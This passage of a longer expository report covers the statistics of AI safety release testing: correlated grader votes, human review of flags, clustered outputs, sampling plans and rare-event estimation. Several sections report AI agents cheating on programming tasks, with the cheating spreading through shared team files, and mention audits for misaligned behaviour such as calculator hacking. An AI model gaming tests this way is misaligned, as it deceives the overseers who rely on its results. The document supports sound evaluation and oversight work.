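On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten votes were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent votes. Adding more votes hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.8, ten votes are equivalent to 1.22 independent votes, and a million are equivalent to 1.25.

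Ignoring the correlation also makes graders look more accurate than they are. A latent class model estimates error rates without human labels by treating the true label as hidden and finding the error rates that best explain the pattern of votes. The standard version assumes the votes are independent, so unanimous votes lower its error estimates. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, it underestimated the total error rate, and its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers never contained the value based on human labels.

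Zhang and Martinez replace the binomial distribution in this model with a beta-binomial one, which gives each item its own chance of getting a positive vote. On the balanced data, the 95% intervals then contained the human-based value 90% of the time. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and ten votes per item, the new model still underestimated a total error rate of 25% by about 19 percentage points. The study also covers only one family of benchmarks, in which each class makes up at least roughly a quarter of the answers, so its results don't show how the model would perform when one output in 200 is harmful.

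Using a panel of different graders helps more, but the panel provides fewer independent votes than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth two to two and a half independent votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was worth about 3.5. Still, in one of two policy areas at Pinterest, a majority vote of three different models had the same FPR as the two members with the lowest FPR, and it caught more violations than either of them. A panel can thus be a better grader than one model, but even its unanimous verdict is a single label that may be wrong, and testers have to check it against human judgment.

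### What humans should read

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calls expert ratings the standard for safety assessment, where the labels involve normative judgment. The practical question is how to spend the experts' time. Reviewing every flag is the obvious start, because there are few of them and a careful reviewer can throw out the false ones. This brings the effective FPR close to zero but leaves the misses where they were. If the reviewers are always right, the options compare as follows:

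| Design | Outputs humans read | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone (TPR 80%, FPR 0.2%) | 0 | 51% | 4% |
| Same grader, humans check every flag | 4 to 8 | 2% | 22% |
| The same with 1,670 uses | 5 to 10 | 5% | 10% |
| Sensitive grader (TPR 98%, FPR 5%), humans check every flag | about 70 | 4% | 11% |
| Humans read everything | 1,336 | 5% | 10% |

The fourth design looks best for the effort. When humans check the flags, false ones only add reading time, so the testers can tell the grader to flag anything doubtful. Dobi and colleagues instead tune their grader to keep false flags down, which makes sense because they normally report the grader's count without checking each flag.

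Every design that leaves unflagged outputs unread depends on the TPR, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the unflagged outputs, though a small sample reveals little at these rates. If 0.5% of the model's outputs are harmful and the grader misses a fifth of those, about one unflagged output in 1,000 is harmful, and a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one. By the rule of three, finding no harm in 300 outputs excludes a missed rate above 1%, which is twice the plan's rejectable rate. Excluding a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless outputs. A small audit will therefore catch a grader that misses a common kind of harm, but it can't distinguish a TPR of 80% from one of 50%.

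Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on suspicious outputs. Pinterest gives each post a risk score from a separate model, samples high-scoring posts more often, and then weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection to keep the estimate representative. This raised the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11. But in a simulation, the most aggressive weighting made the confidence interval nearly three times as wide as moderate weighting did, because a few rarely sampled posts dominated the estimate. Testers who sample this way also can't compare the weighted total with an acceptance number of three, because it isn't a simple count. They need an upper confidence limit instead.

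Human reviewers also make mistakes, and they do worse when harm is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed cancer, the students missed 51% of the cases on average. Taking the majority of seven answers made this slightly worse, because voting amplifies errors that most people make. Reviewing chatbot answers is a different task, and experts may do better than students, but the finding is worrying for the sensitive grader in the table, because only 2% to 9% of its 70 or so flags are harmful. If reviewers missed half of the harmful ones, the consumer's risk would be about 59%.

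The same researchers tested a remedy on a medical labeling platform. Workers got feedback on practice images, and raising the share of cancerous cells in those images from 20% to 50% reduced misses, even though the share among the unlabeled images stayed at 20%. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. Testers could do something similar by mixing known harmful outputs into the review queue with the flagged outputs and the random unflagged ones, and hiding the grader's verdicts from reviewers. They could also use the planted examples to estimate how often reviewers miss harmful outputs, although obvious examples would make that estimate too low.

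One reviewer's label can't serve as the truth either. In one policy area at Pinterest, the panel of three models had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. The test set was probably harder than ordinary traffic, but at that rate a reviewer would wrongly flag about 36 of 1,336 outputs. The majority label of three reviewers had fewer misses and fewer false flags than a single reviewer's label.

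In a plan as small as the running example, the safest choice is to have people read all 1,336 outputs and get a second and third opinion on any output that a reader or the automated grader flags as harmful. The expert panel would then have to settle a few dozen cases. Automated grading is worth its complications once the sample reaches tens of thousands, and by then the testers need a tested estimate of how many harmful outputs the grader misses.

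## When outputs are correlated

Even if experts label all 1,336 outputs correctly, the running plan's two risks hold only if the outputs are independent. The formula uses a single rate p for every output, and it still holds even though prompts differ enormously in how likely they are to draw a harmful answer. It becomes unreliable when testers collect outputs in groups.

### Unequal prompts are harmless

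Suppose testers draw each prompt independently from the target population and let the model answer it once. Let θ(x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x harmfully. The count of harmful outputs is then exactly binomial:

1. Before a draw, nobody knows which prompt will come up, so each output is harmful with probability E[θ(x)], the average of θ(x) over the population, which is p.
2. No draw affects any other, so the n outputs are independent events with the same probability p, and the number of harmful ones follows the binomial distribution.

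One model might have a 0.5% chance of answering any prompt harmfully, while another always answers the same one in 200 prompts harmfully and never the rest. With one answer per prompt, both models pass the running plan 10% of the time.

The proof also holds when the population contains many near-duplicates. If a tenth of a model's traffic comes from one app that wraps every request in the same template, about 134 of the 1,336 sampled prompts will share that template. The binomial formula still applies because each draw had the same one-in-ten chance of coming from that app.

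Economists have had the same argument about survey data. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) concludes that whether to adjust depends on how the sample was drawn. In its example, the ordinary standard errors are right for a random sample of the whole population, even though the cluster-adjusted ones are much larger. The adjusted ones would have been right if the researchers had drawn 100 of 1,000 clusters and sampled only within those.

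### How groups get into a sample

Outputs are most often correlated because the test samples several responses to each prompt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts drew at least one response worse than a standard refusal. Each of those four could have drawn from one to five bad responses, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one of the four prompts drew bad responses about half the time, so the failures did cluster.

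Testers also write many prompts from one template or paraphrase the same request. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as a single unit. For one of its measurements, counting each answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Each answer in a conversation depends on what the user and the model have already said, so if a user has talked the model into a harmful role, several of its later answers may be harmful too. Kaur applies this reasoning to expert testers who adapt each message to the last reply, and counts a hundred such messages as one trial.

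Agents can also affect one another if they share files, memory or a message board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied AI agents that could cheat on programming tasks. Some worked in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. An agent that reads such a file can copy a teammate's cheat, so testing 16 agents in one shared workspace may yield closer to one observation than 16. Resetting the workspace before each run restores independence, but if the product will run agents in teams, the team is the unit to sample.

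### The design effect

The intraclass correlation ρ, used above for a grader's repeated votes, also applies to grouped outputs. For several answers to one prompt,

ρ = Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)],

where Var(θ) is the variance of the risk θ(x) across prompts. If every prompt carries the same risk, ρ is 0. If each prompt always draws harm or never does, ρ is 1.

When harmful outputs are rare, ρ is approximately the chance that another answer to a prompt will be harmful, given that one answer to it was. The exact chance is p + ρ(1 − p), or 30.35% when the harmful-output rate p is 0.5% and ρ is 0.3.

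Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the effect on the count. The variance of the number of harmful answers among m answers to one prompt is the sum of m variances, each p(1 − p), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρp(1 − p). That gives

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is 1 when outputs are uncorrelated. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would estimate the rate equally well.

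Suppose testers carry out the running plan with 167 prompts and eight answers to each, which again makes 1,336 outputs. At ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 and the effective sample size is about 431. More answers to the same prompts would help only a little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 167/0.3, or about 557.

Kaur warns that putting 431 into the binomial formula gives only a rough approximation. The acceptance number would have to shrink in proportion, from 3 to 0.97, but it must be a whole number. Rounding it down to zero gives a consumer's risk of 12%, while rounding it up to one gives 36%.

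A better method is to model the differences between prompts. The beta-binomial distribution assumes that each prompt's risk comes from a beta distribution, and that answers to a given prompt are independent once its risk is fixed. According to Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, researchers proposed it for toxicology, where the number of affected fetuses in a litter didn't fit a simple binomial. The chance of k harmful answers among m answers to one prompt is

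C(m, k) × B(a + k, b + m − k) / B(a, b), with a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ,

where B is the beta function. The chance of passing is the probability that the counts from all 167 prompts add up to three or less:

| True harmful-output rate | Passes if outputs are independent | Passes if ρ = 0.3 | Passes if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99.5% | 94% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 87% | 85% |
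| 0.2% | 72% | 70% | 72% |
| 0.3% | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 27% | 43% |
| 1% | under 0.1% | 3% | 19% |

Correlation flattens the OC curve, so the producer's and consumer's risks both exceed the levels the plan was designed for. At ρ = 0.3, the producer's risk is 13% instead of 5%, and the consumer's risk is 27% instead of 10%. Even at ρ = 0.1, they are 9% and 17%.

The last column, where ρ = 1, is easy to check by hand. A single harmful prompt contributes eight harmful answers, more than the three allowed, so the model passes only if the sample contains no harmful prompt. The chance of that is 0.995¹⁶⁷ = 43% at the rejectable rate and 0.999¹⁶⁷ = 85% at the acceptable rate. The test is then equivalent to a zero-acceptance plan with 167 prompts, which has too few prompts to protect the public and rejects too many acceptable models to be fair to the developer.

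The choice of a beta distribution makes little difference here. If 1.6% of prompts have a 30% risk and the rest have none, p and ρ are the same as before, and the consumer's risk is again 27%. Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, simulated health surveys that use acceptance plans and also found that, for a given amount of clustering, the shape of the distribution hardly changed the risks.

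### How large ρ is in practice

Few published estimates of ρ concern harmful answers. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a ρ of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers provided as much information as 407 independent ones. Bay and Yearick calculated values between 0.41 and 0.61 for the correctness of answers to mathematics problems, using logs with 10,000 answers to each problem. At those values, 10,000 answers to one problem provide about as much information about the whole benchmark as one answer to each of two problems.

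Bay and Yearick also compared five runs on the same problems and found that each problem's success rate hardly varied beyond sampling noise. Repeated answers to a given prompt are therefore practically independent, but they are correlated as evidence about the population because they all depend on which prompt the testers drew.

Sharing a template can make outputs even more correlated. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a mathematics benchmark made by changing the names and numbers in a set of template questions, and found a ρ of about 0.74 for questions from the same template. With 100 questions from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between samples. With 100 questions from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and a nominal 95% confidence interval that ignored the templates contained the true score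 only 51% of the time. For programming tasks from the same software repository, the typical ρ was only about 0.04, but even a small correlation can matter when the groups are large. Twenty tasks from each of two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Evidence on refusals suggests that answers to the same prompt mostly agree. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe. The 0.3 in the running example is therefore plausible, but no one has measured this value for a current model at the harmful-output rates a release gate would use.

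### Remedies and what they cost

The best remedy is usually to draw 1,336 prompts and have the model answer each one once. Hund and colleagues note that surveys with one person per village are as precise as a simple random sample. Testers can likewise draw one variant from each template or one turn from each conversation. For a chatbot with plenty of traffic, an extra prompt is almost as easy to get as an extra answer.

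Groups make more sense when each new source is expensive, as when testers have to build a simulated company for an agent to work in. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues worked through a similar problem for Rwandan health workers' household records in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* (2013). If it costs $500 to include a health worker and $10 to check each household, and ρ is 0.1, checking one household for each of 20 workers costs $10,200. Checking 15 households for each of three workers meets the same two risk limits and costs $1,950.

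Testers who keep the groups have to enlarge the sample. Hund and colleagues describe a shortcut, which is to find the plan for independent outputs and multiply both numbers by the design effect. An exact search with the beta-binomial distribution does slightly better:

| Design, if ρ = 0.3 | Prompts | Answers | Harmful answers allowed | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
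| One answer per prompt | 1,336 | 1,336 | 3 | 5% | 10% |
| Eight answers per prompt, no adjustment | 167 | 1,336 | 3 | 13% | 27% |
| Eight answers, n and c multiplied by 3.1 | 518 | 4,144 | 9 | 9% | 6% |
| Eight answers, beta-binomial search | 540 | 4,320 | 11 | 5% | 10% |

The grouped design that meets both limits uses about 800 fewer prompts but requires grading about 3,000 more answers. Grading more answers per prompt can't reduce the number of prompts below a certain minimum. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues give this minimum as ρ times the sample size for independent outputs, which here is 0.3 × 1,336, or about 401.

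Another option is to count prompts instead of answers, treating a prompt as harmful if any of its eight answers is harmful. If the prompts are drawn independently, the number of harmful prompts is again binomial, but the rate of harmful prompts can differ from the rate of harmful answers. A model that answers harmfully 0.5% of the time has 0.5% harmful prompts at ρ = 1, 1.9% at ρ = 0.3 and 3.9% if the answers are independent. Converting a limit on answers into a limit on prompts therefore requires knowing ρ.

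Testers who skip the conversion and apply the original plan to 1,336 prompts with eight answers each still protect the public, because the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer can't be lower than the share of harmful answers. But the plan becomes very unfair to developers, rejecting 76% of models at the acceptable rate when ρ = 0.3. Counting prompts with at least one harmful answer is more useful when users or attackers will repeat a request, because one harmful answer in eight may be all they need.

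Fixing the mix of prompts can also reduce the correlation. Qiu grouped the problems in another mathematics benchmark by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when samples contained only some of the groups, and 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. If testers know what share of real traffic concerns medicine, law or violence, they can give each subject that share of the sample.

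### Estimating ρ from a handful of harmful outputs

Every grouped design needs a value for ρ, and a pilot is the obvious way to get one. In Qiu's mathematics experiment, a pilot with 15 source questions predicted the increase in the score's standard deviation to within about 16% in most trials, while one with six questions could be off by 38%. The larger pilot took 2,560 answers, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was meant to plan, so it would be worth running only if the developer reused the estimate. For the programming tasks, the published results of three earlier systems gave nearly as good an estimate as those of ten.

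Those benchmarks had plenty of successes and failures, but a release test produces very few harmful outputs. Suppose a pilot has 100 prompts with eight answers each, and ρ is 0.3. The chance that the pilot contains no harmful answers is 68% at a harmful-output rate of 0.1%, and 14% at a rate of 0.5%. If there are none, the estimate of ρ is zero divided by zero, because the data contain no variation between prompts or between answers to the same prompt.

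Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues had this problem at much higher defect rates. In one of their simulations, 5% of items were defective, ρ was 0.1, and each sample had four groups of five items. Around 42% of samples contained no defects, so they could not be used to estimate ρ. The estimates from the rest averaged 0.043, less than half the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.144. Underestimating ρ is more dangerous than overestimating it because it leads to a sample that is too small.

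When the harmful-output rate is low, testers can estimate ρ with less work. They run each prompt in a random sample once, and if the answer is harmful, they run that prompt many more times. The share of these new answers that are harmful estimates ρ. The number of rerun prompts limits the estimate's precision, even if each is run thousands of times. If three such prompts give harmful answers in 5%, 20% and 90% of reruns, the average is 38%, with a standard error of about 26 percentage points.

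To estimate ρ, a developer could get many more prompts from its previous model's recorded failures, or use a harder set of prompts on which harm is common. Either estimate may not apply to the model and prompts being tested. Qiu calls ρ a property of a model and a benchmark together, and its value for the programming tasks ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most systems. In the vaccination surveys that Hund and colleagues examined, ρ fell as coverage rose, so they suggest estimating it where the rate is closer to 50%, which should give an overestimate rather than an underestimate. It is unknown whether ρ varies with the rate of harmful outputs in the same way.

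The cautious policy is to design for the largest plausible ρ. If the true value is lower, the testers have graded more answers than they needed. If they use the 540-prompt design, which assumes ρ = 0.3, and the true value is 0.5, the consumer's risk is about 15%. Designing for ρ = 1 takes about 1,336 prompts however many answers each one gets, so there is no reason to collect more than one answer per prompt.

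### What a fixed benchmark can support

Many safety tests reuse a fixed list of prompts. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) show how to analyze such a test. They give each prompt its own unknown rate, sample several answers to it, and update a beta distribution for that rate. Combining these distributions gives the uncertainty about the average rate across the list.

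With enough answers per prompt, testers could learn the average rate on 167 fixed prompts almost exactly. But suppose those prompts were a random sample from real traffic, with a true rate of 0.5% and ρ = 0.3. The testers' estimate of the rate in that traffic would still have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, because another 167 prompts would have given a different average.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use "benchmark accuracy" for the average over a fixed list of questions and "generalized accuracy" for the average over a wider population of similar questions. NIST, which published their report, notes that evaluators often don't make clear which of the two they are estimating. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is concerned with the wider population, and treats a benchmark's questions as a random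 draw from an unseen "super-population". It adjusts standard errors for related questions that come in groups, and on popular benchmarks the adjusted errors could be more than three times the naive ones. When they are, the effective sample is less than a ninth of the nominal one.

Most safety benchmarks are not random samples, because somebody chose the prompts. Kaur points out that finding no harmful outputs on such a list puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless something links the list to deployment, since all the harm could come from requests the list barely covers. Kaur compared two well-known lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure of similarity, prompts within the lists scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries. The lists may still resemble what attackers send, but Kaur had no data to check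 this. Without a random draw, the consumer's risk of the running plan applies only to the list itself.

### Causes that move every output at once

A random sample from real traffic solves the problem of groups within the test, but all 1,336 outputs come from one version of the system in one period. They share a system prompt, a set of filters and the tricks users currently know. If any of these changes, the harmful-output rate can change for every use at once.

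In the experiments on cheating agents, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work. The researchers traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When they gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. If a developer added a similar sentence to a system prompt after the release test, the test would not cover the resulting product. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 showed that a system prompt can change the harmful rate on a test more than tenfold.

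When a shared cause affects every output in a test, neither a larger sample nor the beta-binomial formula can remove its effect, because the test covers only one state of the system. In an extreme case, Qiu found that when all 40 programming tasks came from one repository, intervals computed by resampling whole repositories never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample.

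Correlated samples are also a problem in manufacturing. Bakeer and Jäger (2025), in *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, warn that ignoring the correlation between successive samples of building materials can make acceptance probabilities too optimistic. Steland (2014), in *Sampling Plans for Control-Inspection Schemes Under Independent and Dependent Sampling Designs*, considers solar panels, which age and whose quality is affected by conditions they share with neighboring panels. Steland's plans call for inspecting a shipment on delivery and again after a period of use, with the risks for the two inspections set together.

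Harmful outputs can be concentrated in short periods even when the average rate is acceptable. Suppose people use a model a million times a day. Its harmful-output rate is 0.05% on 99 days out of 100 and 5.05% on the other day, when a new exploit circulates. The average is 0.1%, the acceptable rate, so a sample drawn evenly from a long period of this traffic would pass the running plan 95% of the time. A sample from an ordinary day would pass 99.5% of the time.

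| | Steady model | Model with bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmful outputs per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful outputs on an ordinary day | about 1,000 | about 500 |
| Harmful outputs on the worst day in 100 | under 1,100 | about 50,500 |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 32 | about 5,000 |

In this example, the correlation between two uses on the same day is 0.025. It has no effect on a test that takes one output from each day, but the design effect is about 1.9 with 36 outputs from each day and about 25,000 with a full day's traffic of a million. Hisakado and colleagues study the same pattern as a mixture of two binomial distributions, with a tall peak at a low rate and a short one at a high rate. Lenders have long needed models of this kind, because a portfolio with a tolerable average default rate can still ruin them if many loans default at once.

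Whether bursts matter depends on the harm. If each insulting answer upsets one person, 50,500 in a day are about as bad as 50,500 spread over several weeks. The burst is far worse if moderators can handle only 2,000 reports a day, or if the outputs are working instructions for the same attack. A developer worried about bursts needs a limit on the worst day as well as on the average. Before release, it can test the model under several system prompts and with the newest known exploits, treating each combination as a separate population with its own sampling plan.

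Testers can also look at where the harmful outputs came from, which the count doesn't show. Suppose a sample spread evenly over 30 days contains three harmful outputs and passes. The chance that all three fall on the same day by coincidence is one in 900, so if they do, the testers should find out what happened that day before releasing the model.

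## When the tolerable rate is too low to count

A rejectable rate of 0.5% is far too high for some harms. The developer in the earlier example set the rate at 0.0005% for usable instructions for violence. A single-sampling plan still works at such rates, but it needs hundreds of thousands of outputs. Several newer methods need fewer, though most replace the consumer's risk with an estimate, and nobody can say in advance how far off that estimate might be.

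### How many clean outputs it takes

The rule of three requires about 300,000 outputs, none of them harmful, to exclude a rate of one in 100,000 at a consumer's risk of 5%, and about 3 million to exclude a rate of one in a million. The last column of the table multiplies each rate by 2.5 billion messages a day, the figure given for ChatGPT in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026).

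| Rate to exclude | Clean outputs needed | Rate at which a model passes 95% of the time | Harmful outputs a day at the excluded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 580,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 5.8 million | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 in 58 million | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 in 580 million | 250 |

A large developer can generate 3 million answers, since ChatGPT receives that many messages in under two minutes, but grading them is harder. A person who reads one output a minute needs 5,000 hours to grade 300,000 outputs, or about two and a half years of full-time work. An automated grader that wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless outputs would raise about 600 false alarms in that sample, and people would have to check them all because a single confirmed case fails the model. If the grader also misses a fifth of harmful outputs,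 the sample has to grow to 375,000.

To pass one of these zero-acceptance plans reliably, a model needs a harmful-output rate at least 58 times lower than the rate the plan excludes. A plan with the running plan's risks, a rejectable rate of one in 100,000 and an acceptable rate one-fifth of that requires about 668,000 outputs and allows three harmful ones.

### OpenAI's search for new misbehavior

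Williams and colleagues ran a test of about this size on GPT-5.4. They sampled about 700,000 real ChatGPT conversations from the second and third weeks after the model's release and audited them for kinds of misaligned behavior that were not among their 20 categories. Their registered hypothesis was that no new kind occurred at a rate of 0.00286% or more, which is one in 35,000. The test came too late to be a release gate, but it has the form of a single-sampling plan:

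- The sample size is 700,000.
- The audit has to catch any new behavior that occurs ten or more times in the sample, so the acceptance number is 9.
- The researchers allowed a 5% chance of missing anything at or above the limit and assumed there were at most ten new behaviors, so the consumer's risk for each is 0.5%.

The Poisson formula reproduces their limit. If λ is the expected number of cases, the plan needs

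Σ e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k! = 0.005, with k running from 0 to 9.

The solution is λ = 20.0, and 20 divided by 700,000 is 0.00286%. A behavior that occurs once in 35,000 conversations should appear 20 times in the sample, and has a 1 in 200 chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

The audit found no new behavior. That supports the hypothesis only if the audit catches everything that occurs at least ten times, which the researchers assumed. If it missed one such behavior in five, the chance of missing a behavior right at the limit would be about 20% instead of 0.5%. If a behavior had to occur 100 times to be detected, the limit would rise to 0.018%. The assumption about the number of new behaviors matters much less, because allowing for 100 instead of ten would raise the limit only to 0.0034%.

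The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is one success, a retrospective run that picked out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because the behavior was relatively common. This success doesn't show that the audit would detect ten odd responses among 700,000.

Even if the assumption holds, a behavior just under the limit would occur about 70,000 times in 2.5 billion messages. OpenAI says that when it runs the method on simulated conversations before a release, it doesn't expect to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million.

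### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without any jailbreak. They first took one "greedy" answer per request from each model, generated by always picking the most probable next word. They then sampled 10,000 answers per request from each model with its usual randomness.

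| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, that is an increase from 5 requests to about 232. Some of the increase could come from grading errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 answers for 63% of the requests that never drew a harmful answer. This judge evidently had a lower error rate, since it flagged nothing for 82% of the requests put to Olmo-3-7B, but some false flags probably remain. The percentages don't carry over to frontier models, which are much larger than the models tested. The experiment still shows that one harmless answer to a request is weak evidence that the next 10,000 will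 be harmless.

Taking 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered, less safe version of the model and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer gets a weight, which is its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Testers with access to both models can calculate these probabilities, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes. With k answers from the unsafe version, the estimated harmful-output rate for the request is

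(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × R(xᵢ) / U(xᵢ), with i running from 1 to k,

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if not, and R and U are the probabilities under the real and unsafe models.

Suppose the real model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, the unsafe version does so once in ten, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely under the unsafe version. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version contains about 50 harmful ones. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. A sample of 500 answers from the real model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

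To build the unsafe version, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, which they partly remove. Removing too much makes the unsafe version write answers that the real model would rarely write, which makes the weights erratic. They therefore blend the two models' predictions, or switch back to the real model after the opening words, and use a tenth of the requests to find settings that keep the estimates stable. The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

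### Why an unbiased estimate can still mislead

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. But a release decision depends on one repetition, and Angell and colleagues don't give an upper limit that the true rate would exceed only 5% or 10% of the time.

Suppose a model's true rate on some request is again one in 10,000, and half its harmful answers are blunt and half are evasive. The unsafe version writes blunt harmful answers 10% of the time and evasive ones once in 100,000 times. A sample of 500 then has a 99.5% chance of containing no evasive answers, and without them the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other 0.5% of cases, the large weight on one evasive answer pushes the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times too high. The estimate is exactly right on average, but nearly every sample understates the rate, and a typical sample contains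 no sign of the error.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They adjust the model's weights to make the rare event more common. As they do so, they monitor how unevenly the importance weights are spread, and pull the altered model back toward the original when the importance weights become unstable. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they don't need examples of the rare event to start, which is useful because finding those examples can be as hard as the original problem.

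Yang and colleagues also tested their method on much rarer events than Angell and colleagues did. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 plain samples, which give little information about rates below one in 10,000. Yang and colleagues used more than 300 events with independently known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the 95th-percentile error on GPT-2 Small averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, so about one estimate in 20 was off by more than a factor of 16. A tester could therefore pass a model only if its estimate is at most one-sixteenth of the rejectable rate. That would be a sensible margin, but only if the method is as accurate for real harms in a large model as it was for test events in models with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

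Liu and colleagues' method generates many answers in parallel without using an altered model. It pauses at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful, judging by the model's internal activity. It copies answers in the groups that seem more likely to turn harmful, drops some from the crowded groups, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group keeps the same share of probability. Testers can reuse the answers if the definition of harm changes, which may not be possible with answers from an unsafe model built for the old definition. The estimate is unbiased at any sample size, but the formula for its error becomes accurate only as the sample grows. A confidence limit from that formula is therefore approximate, and a tester can't tell how approximate when very few answers turn out harmful.

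### From one request to all of the traffic

All three methods estimate the rate for one prompt at a time, and even small changes in wording can alter that rate enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For a question about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated these rates:

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 paraphrases |
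|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

Plain sampling confirmed that the paraphrases matter. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% when the researchers used the riskiest paraphrase of each. A very low rate for one wording is almost no evidence of how the model will answer someone who words the same question differently.

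A release gate needs the average rate over all prompts, so the testers would have to draw prompts at random and estimate the rate for each. This can require more answers than plain sampling. With an intraclass correlation ρ of 0.3, ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would still take roughly 90,000 prompts, even if the testers knew each prompt's rate exactly. At 500 answers per prompt, that is 45 million answers, compared with 300,000 for plain sampling.

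Importance sampling makes more sense when there are few prompts and each one matters, as with a list of the most dangerous questions the developer can think of. It could also be useful for a whole population if ρ were very small, because nearly all the uncertainty would then come from the randomness of the answers.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the differences between prompts. They measure the risk of each prompt in a small test set and use the riskiest ones to predict how bad the worst prompt will be among many more. The procedure has four steps:

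1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability P that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log P), which rises as P rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
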